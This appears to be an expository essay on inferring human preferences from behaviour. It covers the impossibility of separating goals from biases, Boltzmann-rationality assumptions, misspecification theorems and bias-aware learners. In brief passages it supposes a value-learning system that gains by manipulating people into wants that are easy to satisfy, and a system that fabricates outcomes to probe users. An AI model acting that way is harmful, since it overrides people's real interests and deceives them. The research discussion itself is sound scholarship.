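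If a planner p and a reward function R fit a policy, so do −p and −R, where −p does what p would do with the opposite reward. Reversing both signs takes only a short instruction, so for any goal an observer infers, the opposite goal is about equally simple.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the right pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which the operations above add at most a constant number of bits. They argue that ordinary languages qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop, but there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. The size of the constant also matters. A NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier draft (2018) pointed out that the number of pairs this close to the minimum grows exponentially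 with the constant, so being among them may mean little.

Given such a language, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs have close to the minimum complexity and that reversing the signs barely changes a pair's complexity. They only conjecture that the right pair, meaning one that fits people's own judgments of rationality, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason they give is that the right pair must specify every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to distort people's offers more for chocolate than for wine. They also note that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Specifying the right pair would require settling these disagreements, while specifying the policy does not.

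Some other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If running time counts as well as length, the greedy pair seems to do worse, because its planner has to consult the policy once for every action it compares. But the indifferent planner is as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as one that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

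### Noise, bias and taste in one example

In an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. Suppose people normally offer $20 for a box of chocolates, give or take $5. If they first think about a number s, their average offer becomes 15 + s/4 dollars. They offer about $20 after thinking of 20, and about $35 after thinking of 80.

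The simplest explanation is that the chocolates are worth $20 to people and the rest is noise, which a single bell curve can describe. But if ten people think of 80 and offer $35 on average, that explanation becomes almost impossible to believe.

Two other explanations fit much better. In the first, people value the chocolates at $20, but their offers move a quarter of the way toward any number they have just heard. In the second, people have no bias and value the chocolates at 15 + s/4 dollars, where s is the number they heard. The formula is in the planner in the first explanation and in the reward function in the second, so the two are about equally complex. More data can distinguish noise from bias here, but it can't show whether people are biased or actually value the chocolates differently after hearing different numbers.

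*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes anchoring as formally very close to a taste preference. If people offered more for chocolates because they were tastier, rather than in response to an anchor, the mathematics would look much the same, but nobody would call it a bias. Requiring the reward function to be simpler than the planner would give the right answer for anchoring but the wrong one for people with complicated tastes in food or music.

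The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a similar difficulty in what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". An observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. Models are usually judged by how well they predict, but even perfect prediction only lets a system imitate the person. To do better than the person, the system has to discard some of their behavior, and predictive accuracy doesn't determine which parts.

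Simple models of error can be good enough in narrow domains. Christiano thinks this approach can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

### Whether the right explanation could be the simplest

The argument against simplicity has a gap. Each degenerate pair contains a program for the policy, but the shortest such program might work by running the person's real planner on their real reward function. Each degenerate pair would then consist of the right pair plus extra code, so the right pair would be simpler than all of them. The complexity of human bias doesn't rule this out, because there may be no simpler way to produce the same behavior.

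The argument may also prove too much, since a similar argument applies to physics, where few people conclude that simplicity is useless. Physicists explain events by laws that act on initial conditions. A law that ignored the initial conditions and listed everything that happens would take only slightly more code than the shortest program for the events.

One reply is that the right pair contains more information than the policy. It shows how far each choice falls short of the best one, which implies that anchoring is a mistake and that paying more for tastier chocolates is not. In the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is the same for every choice. A program that outputs both the policy and a list of mistakes should be longer than one that outputs only the policy, unless there is a simple way to derive the mistakes from the policy. People have studied rationality for thousands of years without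 finding one. But if the shortest program for the policy already runs the right planner on the right reward function, adding the list takes almost no extra code. The reply therefore assumes that the shortest program works some other way, which is the point in dispute.

Whether the shortest program separates goals from planning depends on how brains work. If a brain stored its goals in one place and made its plans in another, the program might be divided the same way. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If he is right, the shortest program would probably have many parts, and people would still have to decide which to count as goals.

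The sign reversal is harder to rule out by preferring simpler explanations. A planner that picks the lowest score is as simple as one that picks the highest, and a list of costs is as long as a list of benefits, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the scores are benefits or costs. If the reversed pair needed extra minus signs, even ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely, assuming each bit halves its probability, but it can be written without them.

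One reader objected to Armstrong that a person who competently pursues a good outcome might still be physically simpler than one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably achieves the opposite. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) answers that a claim about what someone wants is an interpretation rather than a fact. Both descriptions apply to the same body and brain, so neither describes a simpler physical object. One seems natural because people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent AI could predict everyone perfectly, decide that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong. Anyone who thinks wanting is a particular brain process will reject this conclusion, but they would still need to say which process.

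### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observing behavior. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines a *normative assumption* as an assumption that can favor one planner-reward pair over another even though both produce the same policy.

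One example is the assumption that people's regrets are accurate. When someone regrets a decision rather than just its outcome, this suggests that their planner failed. Another is the assumption that certain differences between situations should not matter. People don't think it irrational to prefer cereal in the morning and curry at lunch, because the time of day seems relevant to what people want to eat. A random number doesn't seem relevant to the price of chocolates, so people call it a bias when seeing one changes how much a customer offers. People may disagree about whether it is rational for a customer to offer less after the seller insults them, but Armstrong considers the lower offer perfectly rational if the insult is also broadcast to the public.

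Economists make the same kind of judgment when they call a pattern of choice irrational because someone could exploit it to take a person's money through repeated trades. A comment on Armstrong's post points out that a person who enjoyed the trades would be paying for entertainment. To call the pattern a mistake, an observer has to assume that people don't enjoy such trades.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are part of their policy. An answer may be a sincere report, a lie or a mistake, and checking it against other people's judgments means trusting those judgments instead. It may still be possible to make fewer assumptions. In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If their beliefs and preferences are the same in both cases, any difference must come from bias. But the comparison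 misses biases that affect both, and it doesn't show whether the action or the approval is biased.

In the optimistic case Armstrong considers, a few labeled examples of biases and preferences might be enough to teach a system the distinction, and it could then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences might be so entangled in the brain that the system would go wrong as soon as it moved beyond the examples. The brain does reuse machinery in this way. For example, moral feelings about purity draw on disgust.

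*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey both the meaning of their words and their actual preferences to a computer, which they could not do ten years earlier. If so, the optimistic possibility looks more likely than it did in 2020. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because language models don't have to deduce people's normative assumptions from choices. They can learn them from text in which people constantly describe each other's goals and mistakes. This text is less helpful where people disagree, as they may about the customer who pays a rude seller less.

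### The Boltzmann rule as a normative assumption

A researcher who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice has already chosen a planner and only has to infer the reward function. If a person picks A over B 88 times in 100, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 implies that A is better by 2 units. With β = −1, the rule describes someone who tends to pick the worse option, and the same choices imply that A is worse by 2 units. No set of choice frequencies can distinguish these two versions, so researchers make β positive based on a separate, sensible belief that people generally choose what they want more often than what they don't.

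The rule also treats every departure from the best option as noise, so it implies that someone who usually gives in to a cigarette while trying to quit really wants to smoke. A random utility model instead attributes all the variation to the reward function and assumes a planner that makes no mistakes. If the utilities can depend on the menu in any way, the model works just like the greedy pair, because the person always wants exactly what they choose. Even if the distribution of utilities is the same for every menu, the model treats slips that occur at a constant rate as things the person wanted.

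These assumptions matter even more when a system can influence the person it learns from. Suppose a manipulative advertisement leads someone to buy a product. The person may always be rational and want the product after seeing the advertisement, or they may never have wanted it and the advertisement overrode their judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both kinds of explanation can fit a person's complete policy, including how they behave when manipulated. A system that gives any weight to the first explanation may gain by creating wants that are easy to satisfy.

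### Looking inside the person

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so the process behind a choice may show more than the choice does. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She can fold, or she can call by matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win big, and in this hand those goals are exact opposites.

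Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. If she judged from the cards that she would probably win, she seems to want the money. If she judged from Bob's confidence that he would probably win, she seems to want Bob to have it. A program for the first case would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. A program for the second would estimate that chance from Bob's behavior and call if it was below one half. Anyone who could read Alice's program could therefore tell who she wants to have the money.

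This works only if the part of the program labeled "chance of winning" represents that, and brains have no such labels. In a companion post, also called *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes between knowing how the parts of a system connect and knowing what they mean. If two parts have similar connections, either one could hold the beliefs or the preferences. Further assumptions can help, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, but these are assumptions about what a preference is.

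Comments on the post raise two opposing objections. One is that preferences may not correspond to any part of the brain, and may instead be something observers infer from the whole. The other is that an AI may find it useful to separate preferences from everything else, as people do. In a hockey game, for example, knowing what each team wants makes it easy to predict what will happen after the teams switch sides. Armstrong agrees that this needs empirical study, but notes that a division that is simple for people may not be simple for a system without their understanding of other minds.

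### Recent attempts to infer both

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the impossibility result and add another kind of data. They train a network on examples of behavior paired with known rewards to infer rewards directly, without a model of the planner. With enough data, its estimates are as good as the behavior allows, even if the behavior is very poor. But people must behave the same way in training and in use, and someone has to know the rewards in the training examples. An experimenter knows them when telling a person which object to move, but nobody can supply the correct reward function for choosing a career.

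Other researchers specify part of the planner. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model what human evaluators believe an AI system did, so that praise from an evaluator who overlooked an error isn't treated as approval of the error. They also determine how much ambiguity about the evaluator's values remains and when it disappears. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed and infers the preferences of someone who is still learning.

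*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates goals and errors together from language models' choices in three games where individual and group interests conflict. The utility function covers the language model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Departures from the best choice can come from discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating earlier actions, or lapses. Allowing for these errors improved predictions of new choices, and the estimates from one game helped predict behavior in the others.

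Better predictions don't show that Abels and colleagues separated goals from errors correctly. They treat discounting as part of imperfect decision-making, while many economists would treat the same impatience as a preference. Reclassifying it would not change any prediction. However, the researchers could check the inferred preferences against known instructions, which observers of people usually can't do. They gave the models 24 different sets of priorities to follow, and the inferred preferences broadly matched them, with some exceptions.

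*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an observer can detect a biased user from the user's choices alone. The user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. Suppose the user recognizes every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40 percent of the time then seems to work .4 + .5 × .6 = 70 percent of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option has a true success rate of 70 percent. In simulations of such biases, classifiers given only the choices did no better than guessing.

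Confirmation bias is easier to detect if the observer can intervene. In this model, the more confident a user is that an option works, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. When the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to distinguish most biased users from unbiased ones. Biechy and colleagues consider this far too disruptive for real use and say systems should never fabricate outcomes.

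The test also assumes that users want successes. Someone who keeps choosing an option after 16 failures may have confirmation bias, or may like the option whether or not it works. Even a complete record of how they respond to forced failures would fit either explanation.

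## What happens when a learner assumes the wrong kind of rationality

Behavior alone cannot separate goals from mistakes, so a value learner has to assume something about the person's planner. Most learners assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational. Nobody's choices follow that rule exactly, so the model is almost always misspecified. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two possibilities. If a mostly accurate model of behavior leads to a mostly accurate reward function, researchers may be able to manage the problem. If a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward function, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. Researchers have proved theorems that support each possibility.

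### What a correct model leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even when the learner's model is right. In a sequential task, *transition probabilities* give the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and the *discount rate* γ determines how much a reward's value shrinks with each step of delay. With γ = .9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts as 9. The *Q-value* of an action is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible. The Boltzmann rule here applies to Q-values.

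Different reward functions can produce the same behavior. One way to turn one into another is *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Suppose a train station has a potential of 5, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ = .9. A commuter then gains .9 × 5 = 4.5 for arriving at the station and loses 5 for leaving it. The loss comes a step later, so it counts as 4.5 and cancels the gain. On any route, the additions sum to minus the potential of the starting state, so no route becomes more attractive than before relative to the others. The learner therefore can't tell a commuter who doesn't care about the station from one who loves arriving there and hates leaving.

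The learner also can't tell how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action. If a lottery ticket wins 1 percent of the time, a reward of 100 for winning and 0 for losing has the same average as a reward of 1 whatever happens. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also doesn't change which policy is better. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, redivision and rescaling turns one into the other.

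If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows it, every reward function that fits the behavior ranks all policies in the same order, so any of them can be used for planning in the same environment. The same is true under *maximum causal entropy*, in which the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for the entropy of their current and later choices. But the two models can predict different behavior from the same rewards. Suppose one shop sells a single cake worth 10, and another sells four different cakes worth 9 each. A Boltzmann-rational person goes to the first shop more often. A person who maximizes reward plus entropy, with a weight of 1 on entropy, values the second shop at 9 + ln 4 ≈ 10.4, so they go there about 60 percent of the time.

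Optimal behavior reveals much less because it shows only which actions are best. If someone always takes the train to work, the learner can't tell whether they would rather drive or walk when the trains stop running. If driving is as good as the train but the person never drives, the learner can't even tell that the two are tied.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate call a model *robust* to a misspecification if a learner that uses the model and has unlimited data still arrives at a reward function equivalent to the true one. The equivalence can be weak, meaning that the same policies are best under both reward functions, or strong, meaning that both rank all policies in the same order.

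| Learner's assumption | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking is ambiguous even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any behavior in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

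A learner that assumes optimal behavior treats every action the person takes as one of the best. If the person ever takes a worse one, the learner gets the best policies wrong. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule can tolerate some mistakes, but it can still misjudge what the person prefers. Suppose a person values A most, then B, then C, but often fails to notice B, and picks A 60 percent of the time, C 30 percent and B 10 percent. The learner correctly infers that A is best but ranks C above B, so it will choose the wrong option for the person when A is unavailable.

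This tolerance doesn't cover a bias that makes the wrong action the most common one, as when someone trying to quit smoking usually accepts a cigarette.

The strong sense of equivalence is demanding because some policies choose at random, and their ranking depends on the sizes of the gaps between options. If A, B and C are worth 4, 3 and 0, then B is better than a coin toss between A and C. If the learner infers values of 4, 1 and 0, the coin toss looks better. A wrong β preserves the ranking because it scales every gap by the same factor, but no other error in the behavioral model is sure to preserve it.

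None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities, even in the weak sense. If the learner assumes that γ = .9 when the true rate is .8, it can't rule out the reward function that gives the station a potential of 5. Under that function, the commuter gains 4.5 for arriving at the station and loses 5 for leaving on the next step. At .9 the loss counts as 4.5, so the two cancel. At .8 it counts as only 4, so each visit seems to be worth an extra .5. With a potential of 500, each visit would seem to be worth an extra 50, and an assistant planning with the true rate would keep sending the commuter through the station.

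The lottery ticket shows the problem with transition probabilities. A learner that believes the ticket wins 1 percent of the time can't distinguish a reward of 100 for winning from a reward of 1 whether or not it wins. If the ticket actually wins half the time, it is worth 50 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. The same problem arises if the learner was right about the old lottery but then has to give advice about a new one with better odds.

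Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result for discounting, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. But the theorem requires the inferred reward function to have exactly the right best policies, and they expect that a small error in γ would usually lead to best policies similar to the right ones. The theorem also allows for every possible reward function. A learner restricted to reward functions that reward only one move could rule out the station's potential, because shaping would add rewards to other moves.

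More varied data can help too. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity for people who maximize reward plus entropy. Its learner chooses which environment to watch the expert in next. In simulated mazes, a version of the method did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. This version often picked mazes in which every goal was walled off. An expert who wanders aimlessly in such a maze reveals that all reachable squares are equally good.

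The main guarantees assume that the learner knows the expert's β. Villin and colleagues extend them to misspecified experts, including those whose β the learner has misjudged. The extended guarantees add an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimal behavior that the model assumes. For someone with an imperfect model, this is more useful than a verdict of robust or not robust.

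### Small errors with large effects

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also measures the size of errors. The learner's error is the squared distance between the true and inferred values of θ, the list of parameters that describes the reward function. The behavioral model's error is its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real policy, which is zero when the two are identical.

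Their first theorem shows that a learner can make a large error even when its model of a person is almost exactly right. When actions can vary continuously, then for any model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward function. The observed actions are the most likely ones for this person, yet the learner's error is more than half the largest possible error.

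A version of their example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person can set a heating dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and θ measures how warm they like the room, also from 0 to 1. The learner sees one setting, .9, and infers from the Boltzmann rule that θ is close to 1. But suppose people with θ below .001, who like the cold, are a billion times more likely than the rule predicts to choose a setting within a tiny interval around .9. If the interval covers one ten-trillionth of the dial, they still land in it less than once in 10,000 choices, so their behavior is almost indistinguishable from what the rule predicts. Yet they are more likely to choose any point in the interval than any point outside it, and a learner that sees them choose .9 wrongly concludes that they like warm rooms.

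The quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall, which is why Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. Their second theorem rules them out by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downward as θ changes, by at least a fixed amount c. This assumption is called *strong log-concavity*. The learner's error then satisfies

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's policy and the model,

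where the first average is over possible datasets and the second is over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

Roughly, log-concavity means that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become more attractive again at higher values of θ. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead them to choose vanilla. The heating dial violates this because the probability of choosing .9 falls by a factor of a billion when θ passes .001. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates it without a contrived quirk.

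The bound applies to a wrong discount rate without contradicting Skalse and Abate's theorem, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data when the model is right. This assumption excludes the kind of ambiguity that the station's potential creates. The guarantee can also be very weak. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount rate of .9 and an assumed rate of .99, their formula limits the KL divergence to 720. A model that gave the person's usual action a probability of one in a million would have a divergence of about 14.

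The learner did better in their simulations than the bound suggests. In small grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a nearby stopping place worth 1 and a more distant goal past squares of lava. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Moves went astray 30 percent of the time, and the person either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too steeply. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew gradually with the error in the learner's model of the person.

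Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner inferred the location of the pad from a policy trained to imitate them. The learner started with a model of a nearly perfect player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitated policy. The error in the inferred location fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large one in the result. But mixing in the players' own behavior ensures that the model moves toward the truth, while adding a bias described in the psychological literature does not guarantee this.

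### Temptation and false beliefs

Researchers had been building specific biases into value learners for some years before these theorems. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a learner that allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + k·d. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth about $3.23 today and the $110 about $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but they switch to the $100 once the 30 days have passed.

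Evans and colleagues apply this to people looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop, and goes in. She didn't foresee that the donuts would tempt her once she was near them. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. Neither route is efficient for someone without these biases, whether they prefer the café or the donuts. A learner that models only noise has to treat at least part of each route as random.

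The learner in the study considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, noise and discounting, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. From Alice's walk, it infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she values the café somewhat more than the donuts but gives in to temptation. For Beth's walk, it can also consider a false belief. If the noodle shop on her route was closed, she may have wanted noodles, expected the shop to be open, and settled for the café.

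In another test, a person ate donuts on two occasions and went to the café once, by Beth's longer route. The learner gave a probability of .59 that the person preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 percent) said the person preferred the café. That result can't be distinguished from an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

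A blog post by Steinhardt and Evans shows how a learner can mistake a bias for noise over a series of choices. A student has nine days to finish a tedious paper, puts it off, and writes it on the last possible day. After six days, a learner that models only noise assigns a very high probability to the student not caring about the paper. When the student finishes it, the learner infers that the whole sequence was mostly random and returns to roughly its original estimate. A learner that also models hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the student not caring.

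A learner's predictive accuracy may not expose the error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A learner that infers the goal could predict all of them, but if it gets a few details of the plan wrong, it may predict fewer days correctly than the first learner.

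### Bias as a source of information

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested biases more systematically by altering the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·[r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

The sum runs over possible next states s′, P is the transition probability, and r is the reward. A planner can solve the equation by starting with a guess for every V and repeatedly applying the equation to update the guesses. Changing one part of the equation gives a model of a person who plans with a particular bias.

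| Part of the equation | Bias | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the maximum | Noisy choice | A Boltzmann-weighted average replaces the maximum |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes, or bad ones, seem more likely than they are |
| Reward | Distorted gains and losses | Large amounts count for less than they should, and losses may count more than gains |
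| Adding present and future reward | Attention to peaks | The best moment counts instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopia or hyperbolic discounting | Later rewards count for too little |

Chan and colleagues created 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried a reward, and each reward had four possible levels, which gave 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with one of the biases acted for up to 30 steps, and the learner updated its probabilities for the 64 candidates. They scored the learner by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true candidate, so lower scores are better. If all 64 start out equally likely, a learner that ignores the data scores ln 64 = 4.16.

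When the learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10, its score could be worse than if it had ignored the data. In those cases, it had become confident in the wrong reward functions and given the true one a probability below 1/64. In a grid world, for example, a myopic person walked to a nearby reward because a larger one lay beyond their planning horizon. The learner assumed that the person had considered both rewards, and concluded that the nearby one could not be much smaller than the distant one.

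When the learner knew the bias exactly, every type of bias except distorted gains and losses had at least one strength that made the person's behavior more informative than perfectly rational behavior. Chan and colleagues chose the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference worse, so they didn't show that biases usually help such a learner.

Noisy choice helps a learner that knows β, because the learner can infer the size of the gap between two options from how often a Boltzmann-rational person picks the worse one. A perfectly rational person always picks the better one, however small the gap.

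Myopia helps in a different way. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver joining a lane with two other cars in it. The driver planned a fixed number of steps ahead, carried out the start of the plan, and then planned again. The four possible reward functions differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing under all four, merging between the other cars. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little, but if it mattered enough, they tried to overtake the front car and went off the road.

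The myopic driver's mistake revealed how much they cared about speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner's score was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 (ln 4) it would get by guessing evenly among four reward functions. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the score fell to 0.690, equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of one half instead of one quarter. The learner assumed the correct horizon in both cases. If it had assumed that the driver was looking further ahead, it might have concluded that they wanted to leave the road.

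In the random environments, a learner that got the bias roughly right often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It usually did better when it knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength, and it also did better when it mistook one form of myopia for another, such as steep discounting for a short planning horizon. This agrees with the more hopeful of Hong and colleagues' theorems, since a rough model of the right bias can be much closer to the person's behavior than a model of pure noise.

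### Setting the rationality parameter

Some of the damage in Chan and colleagues' simulations may have come from fixing β at 10, which makes the learner very confident that the person's choices are good. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues examined what happens when the learner estimates β instead. They found that overestimating β is much worse than underestimating it.

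Suppose a person slips once and picks an option that is 2 units worse than the alternative. If the learner assumes β = 1, it gives this choice a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or about .12, under the true reward function, so the slip is only mild evidence against that function. If it assumes β = 5, the probability is 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about one in 22,000, and the learner may never recover. Underestimating β is safer because the learner draws conclusions more slowly. If the person never slips, the true reward function remains among those that fit best, whatever β the learner assumes.

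This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β preserves the ranking of policies, because their result concerns unlimited data, in which slips appear at their true frequency and a wrong β only changes the scale. Ghosal and colleagues gave the learner five pieces of feedback at a time, so few that a single slip can dominate, and β determines how much weight it gets.

A learner that combines several kinds of feedback also needs a separate β for each. Steering a robot through a task may be much harder than saying which of two recorded attempts was better, so a person's demonstrations may be noisier than their comparisons. In simulations with the same β for both, demonstrations were more informative when β was high, and comparisons were more informative when it was low. A very noisy demonstrator could do almost anything, while a well-chosen comparison limits the person to two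 options that the learner needs to tell apart.

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward function to pursue and measured how well they did. This fixes the scale of utility, which is usually confused with β. In their simulations, fitting β to biased behavior improved the inferred rewards when the bias was myopia or attention to peaks, though often by much less than a correct model of the bias would have. It did not help with optimism, where the best-fitting β varied between reward functions, so a value estimated on one task was wrong for the next.

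In another test of the method, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions in a grid world. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a learner that had estimated how unreliable the demonstrations were could request comparisons instead.

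Newer methods are faster and estimate their uncertainty better, but many keep the same model of the person. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates a full probability distribution over reward functions and can learn from raw screen images of video games. In 100 simulated grid worlds, the true reward fell within the method's 90 percent intervals 90 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for an earlier fast method. The simulated experts were Boltzmann-rational, as the method assumes. The intervals account for limited data and ambiguity in the reward, but not for the possibility that the expert is biased.

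### Options the person never considered

A learner can have the right rule for how people choose and still be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A learner that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. This is the opposite of the truth, because the learner treats the only packet the shopper noticed as one chosen over a better packet.

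Freedman and colleagues simulated this in grid worlds where each route to a goal had a length and passed through some amount of lava. The person chose the best route they were considering, and the learner updated its beliefs as if the person had chosen from a different set of routes. *Regret* here is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the correct set, so negative regret means the error helped.

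| Did the person consider the best route? | What the learner got wrong | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some routes the person considered | .04 |
| Yes | Added routes the person did not consider | −.04 |
| Yes | Both | −.001 |
| No | Added routes, including the best one | .23 |
| No | Added routes, including the best one, and left out some the person considered | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the averages reflect a few bad cases. The worst regret in the last row was about 25. In one such case, the person had only two routes to choose from, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner left out the other route and wrongly included several shorter ones with less lava. Among the routes it considered, the person's was the longest and had the most lava, so the learner inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

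The first two rows are mirror images. If the person would choose the same route from either of two sets, swapping the person's set with the learner's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is then exactly zero, provided that each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. Real errors are unlikely to be this balanced, because people routinely overlook options that a learner with a full list would consider. When they simulated a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that end at the goal, the learner did poorly, with a regret of .67.

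They suggest that a learner should generally assume the person had many options, since this makes the disastrous case in the last row less likely. But this is not always safe. A learner that assumed the peanut shopper considered every packet in the store would make the mistake in that example.

### Learning the bias from data

For all these learners, a researcher decided in advance which biases were possible. In 2019, Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan tried to learn the bias itself from demonstrations of many similar tasks, using a neural network in place of a fixed planner. As Chan and colleagues report, the improvement over the Boltzmann assumption was very limited, and Shah and co-authors blamed this on the network, which was less reliable than exact planning. Hong and colleagues add that Shah and co-authors found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge.

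A better network would solve only part of the problem, because the learner would still need some information about the person's rewards to separate them from the bias.

### Rewards chosen by the experimenter

Chan and colleagues say they used simulated people because real people have a mixture of biases, some of them unidentified. These biases may also affect what people report wanting. If the researchers misunderstood the biases, they would measure the learner's success against the wrong target.

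The experiments with real people face the same difficulty, because someone other than the chooser decided what the chooser wanted or judged it from outside. Hong and colleagues could measure the learner's error because they had placed the landing pad themselves. Evans and colleagues gave people simple stories and compared the learner's answers with those people's judgments, which shows whether the learner agrees with people but not whether either is right.

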